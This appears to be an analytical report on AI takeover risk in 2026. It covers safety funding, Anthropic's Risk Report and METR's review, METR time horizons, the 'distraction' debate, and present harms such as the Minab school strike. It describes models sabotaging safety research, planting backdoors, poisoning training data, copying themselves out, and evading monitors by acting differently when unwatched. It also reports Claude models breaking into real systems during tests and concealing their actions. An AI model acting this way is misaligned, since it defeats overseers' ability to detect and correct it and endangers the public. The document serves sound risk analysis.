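The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, expects donations to be far higher in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its grants, and the OpenAI Foundation is preparing to make large donations. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The *Bulletin* also lists plans by Macroscopic Ventures to donate $100 million and by the Survival and Flourishing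 Fund to donate $20–40 million.

These amounts are far below the 1% of U.S. GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, that Gilson gives as Jones's minimum. Even $1 billion would be about a third of 1% of that minimum. The gap is evidence of neglect only if Jones's target is right, and his target depends on the doubtful treatment of costs. The donation figures also exclude spending by governments and AI companies, and they include money for work on dangers other than takeover.

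Staff numbers would be hard to interpret for a similar reason. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already try to make AI systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. An engineer who does this work may reduce takeover risk without being counted as a safety researcher.

Spending on other AI harms is even harder to add up. Much of it comes from the ordinary budgets of regulators, courts, security teams and health services, which deal with fraud, discrimination and mental illness whether or not AI is involved. Donors spend far less on AI safety than Jones recommends, but that doesn't show that takeover is more neglected than the harms people already suffer. A fair comparison would need total spending on each, counted the same way, and an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve in each.

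## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

Most estimates of takeover risk concern systems that don't exist yet. Companies hold much of the best evidence about the systems they have already built. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models as low. It describes the situation on July 15 and focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally.

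Two months later METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, reviewed the rating. It tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### What Anthropic counted as catastrophic harm

Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms from advanced AI. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic deliberately did not adopt the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53, so an incident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under that law but not in Anthropic's reports.

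The section on misalignment covers an earlier step, in which a model with extensive access to an organisation's systems might tamper with the organisation's work or decisions and make severe harm more likely later. For example, a model could falsify safety research results, and the company might then release a dangerous successor. In February Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, such as from 4% to 6%.

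Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm. In four of them, a model does poor work on safety research, sabotages it, hides backdoors in code for later models or poisons their training data. In two others, it copies itself to outside computers or keeps running undetected inside the company. In the last two, it undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

| Pathway | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
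|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages safety research | People, at first | Nothing immediately, but later models are more dangerous | Yes, if someone notices in time | Gradually | No, but it could lead to one |
| A model copies itself to outside computers | Nobody controls the copy | It depends on what the copy does | Perhaps not | Suddenly | Only if it gains control of the world and severely harms people |
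| A model undermines government decisions | People, at least in name | It depends on the decisions | Usually, if officials find out | Any speed | Only if people lose control for good and suffer severe harm |

Anthropic's rating therefore covers a different risk from *R*, Baum's term for the risk of a takeover catastrophe. It includes sabotage that could end in some other disaster and leaves out a gradual takeover by systems that do what their owners ask.

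Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence a model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. This definition leaves out honest mistakes, though Anthropic's February report had included those made in high-stakes situations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that most of the harm in the OpenAI failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental.

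### Why Anthropic rated the risk as low

Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it breaks the risk into three factors:

expected harm = probability of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

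It mostly describes the factors in words, such as "low" or "very unlikely", and supports them with three kinds of evidence.

Its most important claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, they were bad at reasoning without leaving a written trace, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

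The second kind of evidence concerns alignment. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, had shown no severe misalignment across many situations. Researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and the resulting behaviour was easy to spot.

The third is safeguards. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and that staff would detect at least one attempt and respond. If monitoring caught one attempt in five, a model would go unnoticed about 1% of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup>) if it needed 20 attempts, but 80% of the time if it needed just one. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of detection, which would be wrong if the model could tell when nobody was watching.

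All this evidence depends on the claim about covert capabilities, because good behaviour in a test means little if a model can fake it. As an invented example, severe misalignment might have a 1% chance of existing, a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe if nothing stops it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the models did have strong covert capabilities, the figures might be 5%, 40% and 90%, and the risk would be 1.8%, or 36 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

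Anthropic rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain, although the claims, taken at face value, supported "very low". In February it had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) links the change to cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

### METR's verdict

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this far more to the models' limited capabilities than to their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld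 from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Believing that a risk is low is consistent with believing that the tests might have missed it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the model then passes a test that never raises false alarms. Their estimate should fall to about 1% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 7% if it catches 30%.

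Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. The review is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning than about whether the underlying facts are right.

In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic has not released Model 2, so there is no similar record of public use for it.

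### What a time horizon measures

A risk rating that depends on limited capabilities holds only while those limits last. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems lacked the sustained autonomy needed to cause a loss of control. METR's *time horizon* is one way to track progress towards that autonomy. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

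To calculate it, METR gives people and models the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes, *h* is the time horizon and β is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and β is 1 (an illustrative value), the model succeeds at 90% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks.

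Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the longest time horizon for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers was 27 hours. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress.

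### Why a long task isn't a takeover

The 27-hour horizon is based on METR's tasks, which are mostly software problems that nobody is trying to stop the model from solving. It does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours on anything. In a takeover, a model would face opponents who change their plans, and it would need access to important systems and far better reliability. A ten-step plan with a 50% chance of success at each step and no second attempts would work about 0.1% of the time. A model could do much better if it could retry failed steps unnoticed, which is one reason monitoring matters.

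Models also do worse where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to show the limits of what the model could do. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

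These weaknesses are good evidence against an imminent takeover by one system that outplans everyone, but they are less relevant to a gradual takeover, in which each system might only have to do ordinary work.

### How long could the risk stay low?

If the trend held, time horizons nearly doubled between July 15, the date Anthropic's report covers, and October 20, when METR published its review. Another year at that pace would raise the horizon from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Progress could slow, and nobody knows what horizon, if any, would make a takeover possible.

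Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after joining METR, she thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure is close to her original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

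Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a pace of progress twice what it was before AI accelerated it. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

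METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

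The priority of a fast-changing risk depends on how much time is left to prepare, as well as on the present danger. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and test, and models will be dangerous without it in 12 months. Work on the safeguard should have started six months ago, even if the risk today is close to zero. A funder who waited for the rating to rise from "low" to "high" would start too late.

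The need to prepare early doesn't automatically put takeover first, though. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, a worse rating than it gave sabotage by AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the August report's most serious disclosure also concerned these weapons, because filters meant to stop models from helping to build them had been off in contractors' chats for 11 months. Better models could also make these weapons easier to build, so the case for preparing early applies to both dangers.

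### Does greater capability mean harmful goals?

A sceptic can accept METR's figures but argue that they do not show any model has harmful goals. A model could become much better at programming without becoming more inclined to seize power. In Baum's formula, a longer time horizon may raise *P*<sub>T</sub>, the chance that a system can take over, but it is not evidence about *P*<sub>K</sub>, the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe.

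Some evidence supports the sceptic's view. Anthropic did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected customers in April, had dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, none of which requires a desire for power.

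This is a strong argument against inferring harmful goals from capability alone. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because a much more capable system that did harm just as readily to complete a narrow task could cause one as a by-product. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview also concealed what they were doing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

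The sceptic's reply would justify a low rating for more capable models if researchers could reliably tell whether those models had harmful goals. METR doubts that Anthropic's current methods can do this. If models become capable enough to take over, finding no harmful goals in them will be a much weaker reason for calling the risk low than the models' inability to take over was in July.

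## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts

Many critics of the AI industry claim that attention to extinction or takeover reduces attention to harms that AI already causes. This is the *distraction hypothesis*, and a one-sentence statement in 2023 did a lot to bring it into public debate. These critics object less to any particular risk estimate than to how much people talk about extinction.

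### What the statement said and left open

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to start a discussion and make widely known how many experts took those risks seriously.

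Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed the statement at launch. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists climate scientists and experts on pandemics and nuclear technology among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

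The statement had to leave a lot open for so many people to agree on it. It gives no probability, date or cause, so people could sign it whether they feared a takeover or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. A "global priority" could mean a research programme or a worldwide ban. The statement also mentions only extinction, so it does not cover a takeover that left everyone alive.

Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* argued that warnings like these alarmed people without outlining a specific pathway to extinction or giving them anything they could do. Signing the statement didn't commit anyone to a particular pathway. One signatory, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later argued that ordinary social harms could build up into an existential catastrophe.

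In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and the industry should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, which could happen even if the organisers did not intend it.

### Three separate complaints

Some critics had made their case two months earlier, in response to an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the letter in March 2023 and called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's useful proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, were overshadowed by "fearmongering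 and AI hype". The title refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to describing software as a "digital mind", which they said encourages people to trust its output and shifts responsibility away from the companies that built it. They wanted laws requiring those companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and a say for the people most affected, such as artists and the workers who develop PTSD from filtering AI output.

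The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

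These texts combine three claims:

- Extinction from AI is too speculative to deserve much attention.
- Talk of extinction serves AI companies.
- Talk of extinction displaces action on present harms.

Each of the three claims could be true without the others. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, even though the danger of fire is real. A real danger can also draw attention away from a more urgent one. The distraction hypothesis is only the claim about displacement, though critics often use the other two to support it.

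### How small a risk can people ignore?

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction is too speculative. They pointed out that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if the entire economy were automated, from mining to chip-making, and people could stop automating at each major step.

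Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that such checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed, because it could probably manipulate people and find resources without their help. Gradual disempowerment is another problem for the argument, because people might pass every checkpoint without stopping if each step towards full automation is profitable.

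Richards and colleagues also compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same reasoning could make extinction outweigh every other problem. They note that people don't reason this way about asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity but receive little funding because a strike is unlikely.

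Price's answer, which doesn't use infinities, is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this rule when they treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. NASA broke it in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, but its engineers put the actual rate at around one in 100.

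Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard for AI. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He would treat that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could destroy humanity.

This threshold is very low, and meeting it doesn't make a risk a priority. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. At the $5,000 per life that Thorstad cites for bed nets, a charity could save that many people for $4 million. A danger of that size would deserve some study, but it would hardly deserve to be ranked alongside nuclear war.

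However, the published estimates for AI are far higher, such as the 5% median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that the true risk is zero and gives the 5% estimate a 1% chance of being right. Her overall estimate is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 5,000 times Price's limit and implies four million expected deaths. To justify ignoring the risk, she would need to be much more than 99% sure that it is zero.

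Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies, much as Carlsmith does, that people can't avoid rough judgements, and he adds that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials either.

His argument is effective against *Nature*'s dismissive tone. It is weaker against Richards and colleagues, who accept that some extinction research is worthwhile and object only to making it a global priority. Like Bostrom's calculation about future lives, it gives no reason to rank takeover above other threats to human survival.

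### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues wanted to examine the distraction argument carefully because its supporters had mostly made it in interviews, blogs and opinion articles. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer. Readers can still check the reasoning themselves.

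Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who favour self-regulation, corporate framing of public discussion around future risks, and a political focus on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

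| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT more plausibly caused both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and civil society also take part | Probably not; executives in other industries are prominent too | It could, but companies resist regulation in many industries |
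| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Limited evidence; Google publicly addressed biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model | Probably not; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of restricting what staff could tell regulators about safety risks | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Not mainly; California passed laws on deepfakes in 2024 | Probably not; its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk that year | In principle |

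They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. A law that made companies test their models more thoroughly might reduce both bias and the risk of takeover. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might help with present harms but do little about existential risk.

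Richards and colleagues describe more specific trade-offs. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year, and research time and funding are limited too. Some policies could also conflict. Restricting the release of open models might make it harder for an uncontrolled system to emerge, but it could also hinder transparency and help a few companies monopolise the technology. This argument is stronger than a general complaint about attention because it identifies choices that lawmakers can't avoid.

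Swoboda and colleagues argue convincingly that critics haven't shown that talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms, but they don't rule out that it does. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month about present harms before the extinction statement and 150 afterwards, but would have published 180 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Coverage would have grown by half, even though the distraction reduced it by 30 articles a month. Testing for distraction therefore requires an estimate of how much attention present harms would have received otherwise, which an experiment can provide.

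### The experiments on extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, and nobody took part twice.

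They assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- **Existential risks:** five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a catastrophic threat.
- **Immediate risks:** five about present dangers.
- **Positive outcomes:** five about AI's benefits.
- **Control:** no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. *Capability* meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it, *likelihood* meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and *impact* meant how significant it would be if it did.

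The main results for the extinction headlines are below. The effect is the change in the average rating, in points. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test even if none were true.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
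|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
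| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in Study 1 they made people slightly more worried about them. In Study 3, participants in every condition thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

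Only one result favours the distraction hypothesis, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in Study 2. Its P-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce the fall. Study 3's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small drop in concern is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

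The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Someone filling in a rating scale can give every danger the highest score, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. An editor could drop an investigation into biased hiring software to make room for a story about superintelligence, even if no reader's opinion had changed. Participants also saw just five headlines, while the public has been hearing about extinction for years.

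The experiments are good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. They don't measure budgets, laws or newsroom choices, where Richards and colleagues expect the competition for attention to occur.

### What institutions have done

Swoboda and colleagues cite several indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and organisations working on them continued to receive funding. The British government's AI Safety Summit concentrated on extreme risks, but international meetings often focus on global problems. Climate summits, for example, focus more on warming than on local air pollution.

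Given these indicators, it is very unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed, at least in 2023. They are weaker evidence about smaller effects, because ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics.

Later events have weakened part of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues used in 2024, the California governor's veto of a bill about catastrophic risk. California enacted SB 53 a year later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The fourth effect in the argument is now more plausible because lawmakers in both states have spent time on catastrophic risk, but this doesn't establish that a bill on discrimination or privacy failed as a result.

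The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is a clearer example of narrower attention, because it dropped bias, privacy and some other present harms. Anyone who relied only on that edition would learn less about those harms, though other bodies can study them.

Limited resources can also force a choice among research projects. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that researchers should deal with more urgent harms first, especially as their resources shrank. If a laboratory can afford only one new post, hiring someone to study takeover means not hiring someone to study bias. Whether that is a mistake depends on the size of each risk and how much each researcher could achieve. Calling takeover research a "distraction" presupposes that it deserves less attention.

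### Coxon's resignation

The dispute reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8 (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

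Unusually, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger agreed with him and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He also said researchers only had methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Both were giving their personal views.

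Coxon's post had over 115 million views within days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a specialist debate suddenly reaching lawmakers, investors and the wider public. Many of them were first hearing about AI's dangers through a claim about extinction, which is only one of those dangers.

| Concern | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
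|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 statement | Not specified | Everyone dies | No | Not specified | Only if AI systems take control |
| Coxon's warning | Not specified, though he fears self-improving superintelligence | Everyone could die | No | Possibly by 2030 | Yes, if AI systems take control first |
| The harms that Gebru and colleagues list | A few companies gain power | Workers, artists and others suffer | Often, through regulation | Already happening | No |

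### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Within a week of the resignation, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, existential risk gave them a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also suspected that the same people would profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

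Timnit Gebru renewed her criticism in October, after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI. In an interview reported in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused AI executives of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

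Coxon's finances don't fit the marketing explanation very well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still had a financial interest through his shares in OpenAI, but calling a former employer irresponsible is unlikely to raise its value. His case is weaker evidence about executives, who could believe the warnings and also benefit from them.

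Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the days of alarm, which is some evidence that extinction talk isn't simply good for business. But a brief fall doesn't rule out a longer-term benefit, for example if the industry helped write rules that only its largest companies could afford to follow.

Some critics of the 2023 statement also have commercial interests. Meta's leaders did not sign it, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, argued that present problems deserved full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Companies sell products today, so they may want to play down both present harms and the risk of extinction. Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

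In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains instead that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He thinks journalists treat AI researchers as authorities on the fate of humanity because those researchers build the technology, and he wants critics to challenge the framing rather than argue about probabilities. He also argues, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

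Ball is right that skill at building AI systems doesn't make someone an expert on war, politics or extinction. But challenging how the risk is framed doesn't remove the need to estimate it, and people inside the companies see evidence that outsiders don't, including how unreleased models behave. Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI hype, judges insiders' claims more carefully in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 and thinks the constant focus on it has made matters worse. He still considers Coxon a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but regards some of his other claims as speculation.

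### Is extinction "stealing all the attention"?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts more of the case for concern than the other critics do. In an interview reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he also worried about a thousand other things that were "already going to happen", such as effects on jobs. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and feared that nobody would discuss such choices if the only question was whether AI would kill everyone.

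This is the most persuasive form of the distraction hypothesis because it assumes only that public attention is limited and that some decisions can't wait. It could be true even if the extinction risk is real and the people who warn about it are honest. If companies redesign millions of jobs over the next two years, a debate about automation that starts in the third year will come too late to influence those changes.

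Mollick offered no measure of how much attention extinction had taken, though, and some signs suggest that it did not distract from present harms. Lennard's own examples, opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms, show people acting on those harms while the extinction debate was at its loudest. Fear of catastrophe can also increase support for regulation in general. Futrelle (2026) drew that conclusion in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* that urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

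Researchers can test the claim better now than in 2023, because the surge in attention after Coxon's post began on a known date. They could count news stories, legislative hearings and new grants on jobs, discrimination and surveillance before and after September 8, and compare the changes with those for similar subjects unrelated to AI. If attention to present harms fell relative to those subjects only in the weeks when extinction dominated the news, Mollick would have evidence for his worry. If it rose, extinction talk may have drawn attention to present harms too.

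## Harms already occurring: a school strike and chatbot users in crisis

People who want AI's present harms to get more attention can point to specific victims. Missiles killed about 120 children at a school in Iran during a campaign that used AI to help choose targets, and families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who confided in chatbots. How much AI contributed to the deaths is uncertain in both cases.

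### What is known about the strike in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. That morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Many parents had first heard half an hour earlier or less that the school was closing because of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in conflicts, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and three others. Iranian officials had earlier given a total of 168.

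U.S. forces were using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports and can suggest targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the campaign strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. These accounts establish that Maven had a role in the campaign, but not that it had a role in the decision to hit the school.

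The U.S. government has not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Two U.S. officials had already described a preliminary military finding that the United States fired on the school, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Months later, President Trump said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us," according to Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

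### What officials reportedly found, and what Palantir disputes

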